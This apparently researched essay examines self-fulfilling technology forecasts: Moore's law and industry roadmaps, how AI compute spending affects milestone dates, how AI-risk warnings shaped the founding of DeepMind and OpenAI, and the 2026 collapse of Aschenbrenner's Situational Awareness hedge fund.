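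The roadmaps turned a rough rate into dates and specifications. In the early 1990s, SEMATECH, an American research consortium, sponsored a national roadmap to bring in new manufacturing technology sooner and make American firms more competitive. It later became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. A new generation of manufacturing technology arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s, and every two years afterwards. Each generation made the smallest features 30% narrower, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). If the cost of processing silicon stays constant, transistors get 21% cheaper each year when their area halves every three years, and almost 30% cheaper when it halves every two.

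Flamm concludes that explicit coordination apparently raised the pace. The two-year cycle lasted until 2014, allowing about nine and a half generations in 19 years instead of just over six. If every generation halved the area, transistors in 2014 were about nine times denser than they would have been at the old pace. At Intel, the area per transistor shrank by only about 38% per generation, which lowers the gain to between four and five times. Not all of that gain was due to the roadmap, because Intel had fallen three years behind the memory makers by 1991 and began adopting new generations every two years to catch up.

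Including a development in the roadmap did not guarantee that it would happen. The industry had expected to offset rising costs by moving to larger, 450-millimetre silicon wafers in about 2012, but nobody had introduced them by 2017. Intel and others reportedly withdrew from the roadmap around 2012. MIT Technology Review reported that the 2015 edition forecast that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because further shrinking would no longer be economical.

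### Physics, demand and competition

Chips might have improved at much the same rate whatever people believed. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, thinks the trend comes from the materials themselves, so people could do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. The historian David Brock compares the law to an act of Congress that the leading firms in effect passed because it helped them coordinate. Neither view fully fits the record. If the materials set the pace, it is hard to explain why the cycle shortened from three years to two around 1995. Brock's comparison doesn't easily account for the end of the two-year cycle in 2014, since chip makers had every reason to want it to continue.

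Demand could also explain Moore's law. The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* describes how each generation of smaller transistors enlarged the market for chips, which paid for research on the next. This would have happened without any published forecast. Tuomi argues instead that the needs of final users played only a limited part and that the supply of new chips outpaced those needs. He also denies that Moore's law drove the industry. In his view, none of its common versions was ever accurate, and people picked data afterwards to fit it.

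An inaccurate forecast can still influence people, as the run on Merton's bank showed. Tuomi's objection does count against the informal law, because a supplier cannot schedule a machine around a doubling time that might be anything from one year to more than two. The objection is much weaker against the roadmaps, which gave dates.

In the early 1980s, competition may have done more than either belief or demand to keep chipmakers to the expected pace. Mollick's example is the 64-kilobit memory chip. The cost of making these chips fell quickly as output grew, so the first firm to sell them could undercut later ones. American firms tried to prepare for the following generation too, and their new techniques caused delays. Japanese firms improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. When American firms had the market to themselves, the whole generation would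 have come out late. Once Japan was competing, firms could not safely fall behind the expected pace or risk a delay by trying to get ahead of it.

Moore's law was therefore probably self-fulfilling to a limited extent. Chips would have improved a great deal without it, but the shared schedule helped them improve faster for about twenty years. Moore came to a similar view. He was long embarrassed by the name, but grew more relaxed once the law had become "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

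### Why AI companies buy so much computing power

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. AI companies expect this to continue, and they use that expectation to raise money. They spend the money on chips and data centres and train larger models. If those models are better, the expectation seems correct, and investors are willing to fund even larger ones. The process stops if more money does not produce better systems, as happened with the expert systems of the 1980s.

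*On the economics of techno-scientific promises* points out that calling a trend a "law" makes the future seem inescapable, as long as people supply enough resources. It also warns that methods without early support stop being viable options. If nearly all the money goes to methods that need huge amounts of compute, those methods will produce nearly all the results, and nobody will find out how well the alternatives would have done.

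Because computers get cheaper, a forecast date affects spending even among people who already agree that more compute brings more ability. Suppose the price of a given amount of compute falls by 30% a year, roughly the best rate Flamm calculates for transistors. A company that waits three years would then pay about a third of today's price. Waiting is sensible if AGI is twenty years away, but a company that expects a competitor to have it in three years will buy now.

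The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* reports that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon spent nearly $170 billion on AI in the first three quarters of 2024, 56% more than in the same period of 2023. They were then on course to spend over $250 billion in 2025. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres over four years. China and the European Union responded with programmes of about $138 billion and €200 billion. The compute in the largest AI systems was growing about fourfold a year in 2025, according to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's reply to critics of the scenario of the same name.

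Forecasts of AGI did not cause all of this spending. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users when the Centre for Future Generations compiled its figures, and answering their questions takes compute whether or not AGI is near. The totals are therefore an upper limit on the spending that the forecasts could have caused.

### From money to dates

A simple calculation shows roughly how far extra spending can move the date of a milestone. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. If a milestone needs M times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the milestone is ln M / ln g years away. The table assumes M = 100.

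| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to a 100-fold increase |
|---|---|
| 1.43 times (flat budget, compute 30% cheaper each year) | 12.9 |
| 2 times | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 4 times | 3.3 |
| 5 times | 2.9 |

If compute grows fivefold a year instead of fourfold, it reaches the milestone only about five and a half months sooner. At that point, the industry has nearly twice as much compute as it would have had at the slower rate.

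The first row shows how much depends on investors. If budgets stayed flat, falling prices alone would take almost thirteen years to produce the 100-fold increase. If compute grew fourfold each year, the increase would take nearly ten years less, but the final system would cost 31 times as much as today's largest, even with compute getting 30% cheaper each year. With fivefold annual growth, it would cost 36 times as much, because prices would have less time to fall.

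These figures leave out limits on supply that could matter more than money. Chip factories and power stations take years to build. If chip makers are already producing all they can, extra money raises prices or moves chips from one buyer to another, and the total number of chips hardly changes. In that case, a forecast that attracts investment makes AI more expensive without bringing it much closer.

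The table also doesn't separate better algorithms from more computers. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while compute grows fourfold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and the milestone is 1.9 years away. If compute grew fivefold instead, the milestone would arrive less than two months sooner. On a logarithmic scale, fourfold growth in compute accounts for 56% of the progress in this example. The lower compute's true share, the less an investor can change the date by buying chips. But researchers also need compute to test new algorithms, so buying more chips may also speed up algorithmic progress.

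Skill can also substitute for compute. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses, in a comment that the AI Futures Project endorses, that the median employee of an AI company is ten times worse at using compute than the best. If so, making everyone as good as the best would help as much as about twenty months of fourfold growth. Nobody knows whether the right multiple is 100. If it were 1,000, moving from fourfold to fivefold growth would save about eight months.

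### Whether investors need to see results

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that AI progress tends to slow itself down as AI becomes more important. Nimble start-ups turn into corporate service providers, serving customers takes up compute that could have gone into research, and the public begins to resist. The AI Futures Project agrees that these effects are real and important, but expects most of the decisive progress to happen inside companies, before AI has spread much further through society.

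Leicht anticipated this reply. He argues that investors and governments are gambling on predictions about AI. Progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at every intellectual task, needs their investments to keep growing, and the more they invest, the more evidence they will want. Companies therefore have to put their systems to successful use quickly and publicly. But serving the customers who reassure investors uses up compute that the companies also need for progress towards superintelligence.

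The AI Futures Project answers that the last stage, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will take only about a year, and that private demonstrations can keep investors paying for that long. It cites Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that investors valued at $30 billion before it had any product.

The answer is reasonable for that one year, but the companies have to reach it first. If they need 100 times more effective compute, and it grows fourfold a year, investors have to keep funding them for more than three years while the cost of the largest system rises about thirtyfold. Safe Superintelligence shows that some investors will pay for a promise alone. But they valued the entire company at $30 billion, and four large companies were on course to spend more than eight times that on AI in 2025 alone. Leicht's argument is therefore stronger for the years before the last stage than for the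 last stage. It also allows for the companies to succeed, because if customers pay for enough AI services, the companies will have the visible results that Leicht says they need.

### How disappointment could reverse the process

*Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes cycles in which expectations grow and then more or less suddenly lose their power to coordinate people. In AI, this could start with a large model that is only slightly better than its predecessor, or with revenue that grows more slowly than debt. Investors would then ask for better terms or stop lending, as some might after a fall in share prices like that of July 2026. AI companies would order fewer chips, and their next models would improve less. The sceptics would seem to have been right about the technology, even if the slowdown was mainly due to the shortage of money.

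Judging by the table, such a reversal could move the date further than an equally large burst of optimism. Compared with fourfold growth, fivefold growth brings the date forward by five and a half months, but threefold growth delays it by more than ten months and twofold growth by over three years. A one-time loss of compute delays it much less. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced data centre by 15 to 17% or more. At fourfold growth, the industry makes up for that in five or six weeks. Even losing half of all compute would delay the date by only six months if growth then resumed at the old rate.

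The AI Futures Project expects economic trouble mostly to cause a one-time drop, lowering the trend by a constant percentage without changing its growth rate. That seems right for tariffs, but less so for lost confidence, which would reduce the growth rate for as long as it lasted. The project accepts that a recession might matter more than tariffs, and that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public protest could together delay its scenario into the next decade. If these three events were independent and each had a 30% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 66%.

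The promise of AGI may survive disappointment better than most others. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI's vague definition and distant benefits make the promise nearly impossible to disprove, which helps it keep attracting money. Companies can also change what they promise more easily when a technology has many possible uses. But every large model tests the narrower expectation that more compute brings more ability, much as every generation of chips tested Moore's law. Investors who stopped believing this could cut their spending within months, even if they still had hopes for AGI. The data centres they had already paid for would remain, and could make it cheaper for someone else to start again.

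## Early warnings about AI and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

Two of the most important AI laboratories are DeepMind, founded in London in 2010 and now owned by Google, and OpenAI, founded in California in 2015. Several of their founders had read predictions that machines would overtake people, some of them by writers who meant to warn the world. If the warnings helped lead to the founding of these laboratories, they may have hastened what the writers feared.

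### Kurzweil, Legg and Yudkowsky

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by conversing so well that judges would take it for a person. He repeated the date in 2005. On his episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled that the prediction alarmed people at Stanford, which held an international conference. He expects the "singularity", when computers change what people are, in 2045.

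Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that he formed his view of AGI around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's book. He came to believe that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He expected this to make algorithms that could use more of both steadily more valuable, so people would probably find them, and better algorithms would then attract more investment in computers and data. Legg thought that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI. He was recalling events from more than twenty years before, and he had earlier dated the prediction to 1999, but he identified the book and the steps of his argument.

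Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and they founded DeepMind the next year with Hassabis's childhood friend Mustafa Suleyman, according to TIME. Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, describes how they raised money for a company whose aim most investors thought absurd. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who had become known for warning that such machines could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky introduced the two founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who put money into DeepMind. The Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, had already awarded Legg a $10,000 prize.

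Thiel had his own reasons for investing in DeepMind. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) describes Hassabis winning him over at a party by talking about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. McDowell (2026) reports Hassabis's recollection of telling investors that DeepMind would first solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else". Neither account mentions a date for AGI or a danger from it. According to another *Book review* of Mallaby's history, published on the forum LessWrong, Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was contrarian. Hassabis himself was never part of the Singularity crowd, but Yudkowsky's warnings had built a network of people who took AGI seriously, and DeepMind's founders used it to reach Thiel.

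### Bostrom's book and the OpenAI emails

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could destroy them while pursuing almost any goal, because it would seek resources that people also need. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, recommended the book in a 2015 blog post that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post, he asked governments to monitor the companies developing the technology, require safeguards and pay for safety research. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

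Altman's posts warned about superhuman AI without giving a firm timeline. He thought it was probably decades away, but wrote that it was hard to have strong opinions about whether it would take ten years or a hundred.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email that Sam Altman sent to Elon Musk on May 25, 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". By June, he was proposing a laboratory to create the first general AI, with safety as a leading requirement. He was also planning a public letter calling for regulation, but advised waiting to release it until the laboratory was under way.

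People who believe a technology is dangerous have a reason to avoid or restrict it. Altman came to see AI's danger as a reason to build it because he also believed that AI was coming whatever he did and that Google would otherwise control it. Forecasting that a technology is inevitable can therefore lead people to join a dangerous project they would otherwise have avoided. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that investors and technologists who present themselves as guardians of humanity's future can make extreme risk-taking look like an ethical duty.

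Musk's alarm cannot have started with Bostrom's book, because he had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it in early 2014, months before the book came out. He gave a more personal explanation when he testified in the lawsuit in April 2026. He said he had asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him as saying that OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'" But that quarrel depended on Musk already believing that AI might become powerful enough to cause human extinction. Musk also had a legal interest in stressing his own part in the founding. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI in May.

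The emails also show how a short timeline made Musk more willing to spend. On February 19, 2016, he told his colleagues that DeepMind's chance of succeeding rose every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He called for "a high sense of urgency" and said it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Three days later, when OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman asked how much to pay recruits, Musk told him to go higher and do whatever it took. Because this forecast was private, the emails are evidence of how a forecast can affect spending, but not of the effect of publishing one. Musk's rule about competitors is risky if every laboratory follows it, because each will then believe that the others are closer to AGI than they are and will speed up to catch them.

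OpenAI's founders also received a warning about their plan to share their research so that no single company would control AI. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) called the plan dangerous and objected that they were worrying about who would use superintelligence when nobody knew how to control it. A correspondent sent the essay to Musk in January 2016. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything until then was the right strategy for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". The objection may have strengthened their case for secrecy, but it did not make them hesitate to build the technology.

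### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

On February 3, 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested Altman and many others in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone respectable discussed the subject, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023).

The part about DeepMind agrees with Mallaby's history, but the part about OpenAI rests mostly on Altman's word. None of the 2015 emails in the collection mentions Yudkowsky or Bostrom, though many mention Google and DeepMind. Muehlhauser's help with the blog posts shows that Altman was in touch with Yudkowsky's circle that year, so some influence is likely. But the tweet is weaker evidence than a message from 2015 would be, because Altman wrote it when Yudkowsky was publicly accusing AI companies of endangering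 everyone, and telling a critic that he had done more than anyone to bring about the danger is an effective retort.

Yudkowsky agrees that OpenAI mattered enormously. He has written that its launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and he blames the people who launched it. Others defend the warnings even if Altman is right. In a discussion of *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, one commenter argued that market forces would eventually produce AGI anyway, so the only choice was whether it came with a warning. This defence works only if the warnings did not bring AGI forward by much. If they brought it forward by ten years, safety researchers lost ten years of preparation.

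### Without the warnings

The strongest rival explanation for the AI boom is the success of a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built without any influence from Yudkowsky or Bostrom. In 2012, it won by a wide margin in the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify the contents of photographs. The network learned from more than a million labelled pictures and ran on graphics chips made for video games. The computing power it needed would have been much more expensive a few years earlier. Legg said in 2023 that ImageNet had been very influential in attracting investment, and pointed out that DeepMind had no part in it.

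Commercial interest followed quickly. By late 2012, Thiel had stopped investing further in DeepMind because AI had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream. Facebook offered more than Google for the company, though Hassabis chose Google, which bought it in 2014. Brockman's notes from February 2016 show what researchers could earn by then:

| Researcher's position | Annual pay |
|---|---|
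| OpenAI's standard founding salary | $275,000, plus a small stake in Y Combinator companies |
| Offer from DeepMind to one OpenAI recruit | $250,000 |
| A leading researcher at Google | $165,000, plus $600,000 in shares |
| A researcher at Facebook | $800,000, much of it in shares |
| Verbal offer from Facebook to one OpenAI recruit | about $1.25 million |

Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk and Altman exchanged a draft announcement that acknowledged the low pay and expressed hope that the goal would matter more. Just before the launch, Altman said recruits were joking that DeepMind's counteroffers did not have "do the right thing" on their side. The mission therefore helped OpenAI hire researchers for less than they could earn elsewhere. These researchers would almost certainly have worked on AI somewhere, so the mission had much more effect on who employed them than on how many people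 worked on AI.

The warnings mattered more to DeepMind than to OpenAI because of their timing. In 2010, few investors would consider AGI, so one introduction could make a large difference. By 2014, two of the world's richest companies were bidding for DeepMind. If Hassabis and Legg, without Yudkowsky, had found no backer until the ImageNet result made AI attractive, DeepMind would have started two or three years late. AGI would be delayed by less, because other laboratories were working on the same problems. Hassabis might also have met Thiel some other way.

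OpenAI's effect on the pace is harder to dismiss, even though the company was founded when money was plentiful. Hassabis had hoped that the best researchers would build AGI together in a single careful project. According to Mallaby, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at a 2015 meeting of its safety board and then backed OpenAI, a competitor. In late 2022, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT after hearing a rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. The rumour was false, but ChatGPT's success ended much of the industry's caution about releasing new models, and Hassabis told Mallaby five months later, "This is wartime."

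Musk testified at trial that he would have created something like OpenAI on his own (Robertson, 2026). If so, Altman's reading of Bostrom made little difference, though Musk's own fear of AI still mattered. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. His LessWrong reviewer is unconvinced, and points out that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China are today have agreed to limit nuclear weapons. Google and Facebook would have competed with each other anyway. The warnings probably added a well-funded laboratory that aimed explicitly at AGI and hurried because its founders feared what DeepMind would do.

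In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and thought too few people were aware of it, but he said greater awareness could do harm as well as good. By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, he said, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

### Legg's steady date

Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (December 2009) reported that Legg expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. On the last day of 2011, Legg said his prediction had not changed. It was a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming no catastrophe such as nuclear war. When asked that year for the date by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving, he said 2028, and he gave the same answer in 2023.

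A log-normal distribution has a long tail of late dates, so its mode (the most likely year) comes before its median, which comes before its mean. Measured in years from the forecast, the median is the cube root of mode × mean². Counting from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years away and the mean 16, which gives a median of about 14.9 years, or late 2026. Legg's distribution was therefore slightly more optimistic than "50% by 2028".

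Much of this was foresight, since Legg named the causes as well as the date, and models did begin to train on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. He was wrong about some details, such as his expectation that computers performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would be commonplace by 2020. No supercomputer officially reached that speed until 2022. There is also a selection effect, because people single out Legg's date now that it looks good, while other confident dates, such as Herbert Simon's from 1965, were wrong.

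But Legg also helped to produce the evidence in his favour. In 2011, he predicted a "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind built one of the closest matches, Gato, a single model that could handle text, images, video games and a robot arm. It appeared in 2022, about two and a half years late. Asked whether DeepMind had accelerated AI, Legg said that it had, perhaps by "a bit", but that other people are often close to the same good ideas and would have had most of them before long.

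Legg's date offers a rough check on that answer. He derived it from general trends in computing and data. If those trends alone led to AGI in 2028, and the laboratories then brought it forward by a decade, AGI should have arrived well before now. The date still looks reasonable, so either the laboratories saved little time or the trends alone would have taken longer than Legg thought. We can't tell which from the date alone. Either way, Legg's decision to build AGI probably mattered more than his decision to publish a date, because Thiel, Google and Facebook all had other reasons to pay for the work. His forecast was most likely a case of foresight, with a modest amount of self-fulfilment.

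Legg's estimate has changed more than the constant year suggests. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he now separates "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and would come three to six years later. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026) reports that on November 25, 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%. Someone who had kept his 2011 distribution and seen no AGI by that day would have put the chance of AGI before 2028 at about 15%. Legg had become much more confident, though about a target that may be easier than the one he had in mind in 2011.

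### Recruits to safety research, and the resignations of 2026

Short timelines also drew people into AI safety work. DeepMind's first AGI safety hire, around 2013, would agree only to work part-time because he feared that giving up other AI research would damage his career. Legg believes that DeepMind's safety group and its papers later made the subject more credible. In 2011, he had predicted that the study of AGI's risks would stay on the fringe until people took seriously the idea of human-level AI within their lifetimes. On this account, forecasts helped safety research by making it a respectable career. But many of the jobs were at the companies building AGI, so people who took them because of the warnings could also make those companies more capable or more trusted.

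Some employees later left AI labs over the same fears that had motivated the labs' founding. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

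The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he has stayed at the company. The two men agree about the danger but disagree about whether staying does any good if others will build the technology anyway, so a more alarming forecast would not settle their disagreement. Altman put the same question to Musk in 2015.

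According to Digital Market Reports (2026), David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". On October 8, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

Whether such departures delay AGI depends on who leaves. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so when he resigned, his company lost someone who worked directly on making its systems more capable. A company can usually replace one such researcher, but replacing fifty at once would be harder. If safety staff were slowing releases by insisting on tests, their departure could instead bring AGI closer, unless it led regulators to step in or made talented people unwilling to apply.

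## Situational Awareness, the essay that became a hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling future superhuman AI until the company fired him in April 2024. According to Fortune's October 2025 profile, OpenAI accused him of leaking internal information, while he blamed a memo he had written about the company's weak security. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay forecasting AGI by 2027, and launched a hedge fund of the same name to buy shares in companies that would profit if he was right. He has acted on his forecast with billions of dollars, and regulatory filings show part of what he bought.

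### How he reached 2027

Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. In the essay's first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimated that training compute for the largest models was growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and that algorithms were becoming more efficient at about the same rate. Together these trends multiply effective compute by ten each year. His third source of progress was "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Examples are letting it reason step by step, operate a computer, or work on a problem for weeks.

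Aschenbrenner compared OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. By his count, effective compute had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between them. He expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about five. He thought a second jump of that size could well produce AGI, which he defined as a system that could "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer".

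Aschenbrenner's best guess of five orders of magnitude depends on investment. Four years at his trend rates gives only four, two from compute and two from algorithms. Getting to five requires somebody to build a training cluster (a very large group of linked chips) for $100 billion or more. He called this plausible but was more confident in a cluster costing tens of billions. His AGI forecast therefore included a forecast of how much investors would spend, and some of those investors would read the essay.

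In a later chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he extended the trend to a cluster costing over $1 trillion by about 2030. It would need 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of current US electricity production. He expected total AI investment to rise from about $150 billion in 2024 to about $500 billion in 2026, and possibly to pass $1 trillion in 2027.

Aschenbrenner admitted that his error bars were large, and that progress could stall if companies ran out of text to train on. But he thought this decade was the most likely time for AGI, because spending could not keep growing so fast once a single cluster cost $1 trillion. If AGI had not arrived by the early 2030s, he expected "a long, slow slog".

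### The forecast in December 2026

| Prediction from June 2024 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer by the end of 2027 | Open, with a year left |
| Models master GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, within a generation or two | Correct |
| Electric power is the main limit on building data centres | Largely correct |
| AI investment grows from $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026 | On course or ahead through 2025 |
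| A large technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | Too early |
| A training cluster costs over $1 trillion by about 2030 | Open |

When Aschenbrenner wrote, the best model answered about 60% of GPQA questions correctly, and experts answered about 80% of those in their own field. Dubach's May 2026 scorecard, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, lists 88.4% for GPT-5 and 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dubach also credits Aschenbrenner with seeing the power shortage before most of the industry did. But Aschenbrenner underestimated how hard the shortage would be to fix. He thought natural gas could solve it, with new plants taking about two years to build. Buyers of the largest gas turbines have since faced waits of up to six years.

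His investment figures were, if anything, too low at first. The four largest spenders alone passed his 2024 total for the whole industry within nine months, and were on course to spend much more in 2025. AI revenue grew more slowly than he expected. In March 2026 the highest estimate for any company was about $60 billion a year. Even doubling every six months, as he assumed, would have raised that to only about $85 billion by the middle of the year.

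The essay's forecast of AGI by 2027 is still unresolved. AI labs still need human researchers, but the date seems less far-fetched than it did in 2024. Shane Legg now thinks minimal AGI before 2028 is more likely than not, although that is probably easier to achieve than AI that can replace AI researchers.

Investors who believe a forecast of investment can help make it come true by investing, but they can influence GPQA scores only indirectly, by funding better models. Aschenbrenner's successful spending forecasts are therefore weaker evidence of foresight than his successful GPQA forecast, unless his influence on spending was small.

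### Backers and bets

The fund's first money came from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and from Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. The essay probably did not persuade them to invest. Fortune reports that Friedman contacted Aschenbrenner after reading a blog post in 2023, and that Patrick Collison had met him in 2021. The essay may have mattered more to later investors. Graham Duncan, an experienced hedge fund investor who put in his own money and now advises the fund, said he "found his paper provocative".

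Other investors also began to follow Aschenbrenner's opinions. In January 2025, AI shares fell after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it had built cheaply. Aschenbrenner's fund bought, and a major technology fund reportedly decided against selling after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine." The story is second-hand, but it is unusually direct evidence of a forecaster changing another investor's decision.

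The fund mostly bet on suppliers of electricity and computing power. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) lists Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, as the fund's largest disclosed holding early in 2026. The fund also held CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and several bitcoin miners whose sites already had large electricity connections. By July it held the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Sandisk and the cloud company Nebius, according to *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026). It had also shorted software stocks, borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.

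These bets paid off for a while. The fund gained 47% in the first half of 2025. It gained 439% after fees in the first half of 2026, according to a Financial Times figure cited in *The Big Lesson from the Implosion* (Kim, 2026).

Borrowing magnified the fund's gains. Roytburg (2026) writes in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own capital. Kim cites a report that it was leveraged "as much as four times", which could instead mean that it borrowed three dollars per dollar of capital and held positions worth four times its capital.

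Even the lower figure is dangerous. Suppose a fund has $1 billion of capital, borrows $3 billion and buys $4 billion of shares. If prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $3.6 billion. The fund still owes $3 billion, so its capital is down to $0.6 billion and its shares are worth six times that. To get back to four times, it must sell $1.2 billion of shares, a third of everything it holds. If those sales push prices down further, it has to sell again. If prices instead rise by 10%, the fund must buy another $1.2 billion of shares to stay at four times. Leveraged funds therefore tend to buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

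### July 2026

AI shares fell through July as investors worried about the cost of data centres, the lack of clear returns and higher borrowing costs. Chip shares had their worst month since 2002. Many of the fund's largest holdings lost 40 to 50%, while the software shares it had bet against rose sharply.

On Friday, July 24, Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors about the losses, and word soon spread. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, betting that it would have to sell too. Over the next three trading days, several of the fund's main holdings fell by another 30% or more. Its banks made margin calls, which are demands for more collateral when the assets behind a loan lose value. The fund sold shares to raise the cash, and prices fell further.

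By Wednesday, July 29, Aschenbrenner was trying to sell private investments as well, including $3.5 billion of the fund's stake in Anthropic. That deal collapsed. He negotiated past midnight with Citadel and Millennium, two much larger hedge fund firms. Before the market opened on Thursday, Citadel bought most of the public portfolio at more than 10% below its market value, and Aschenbrenner used the money to repay his lenders.

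Sen and Saini (2026), who saw the letter he sent investors that day, report that the fund lost 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year. These figures are consistent with the earlier gain of 439%, which would have turned $100 into $539. Losing 67% of that leaves about $178.

Shares the fund had owned rose 15 to 25% within hours of the news. Citadel had sold about 80% of the portfolio by late August, at a large profit, according to *Citadel sold 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio gathering huge profits* (Knab, 2026).

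The trading firm Jane Street, which had invested in the fund, lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about ten years. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*, attribute only part of the loss to the stake in the fund and to bad bets on Asian shares. Jane Street had still made over $40 billion in net trading revenue that year, and investors bought its new bonds in August. American officials demanded information about the fund's trading, according to Fortune's *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (2026). In September the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England stepped up their checks on banks' dealings with large trading firms, according to Hedgeweek's *Fed and BoE tighten scrutiny of banks’ trading-firm exposures*.

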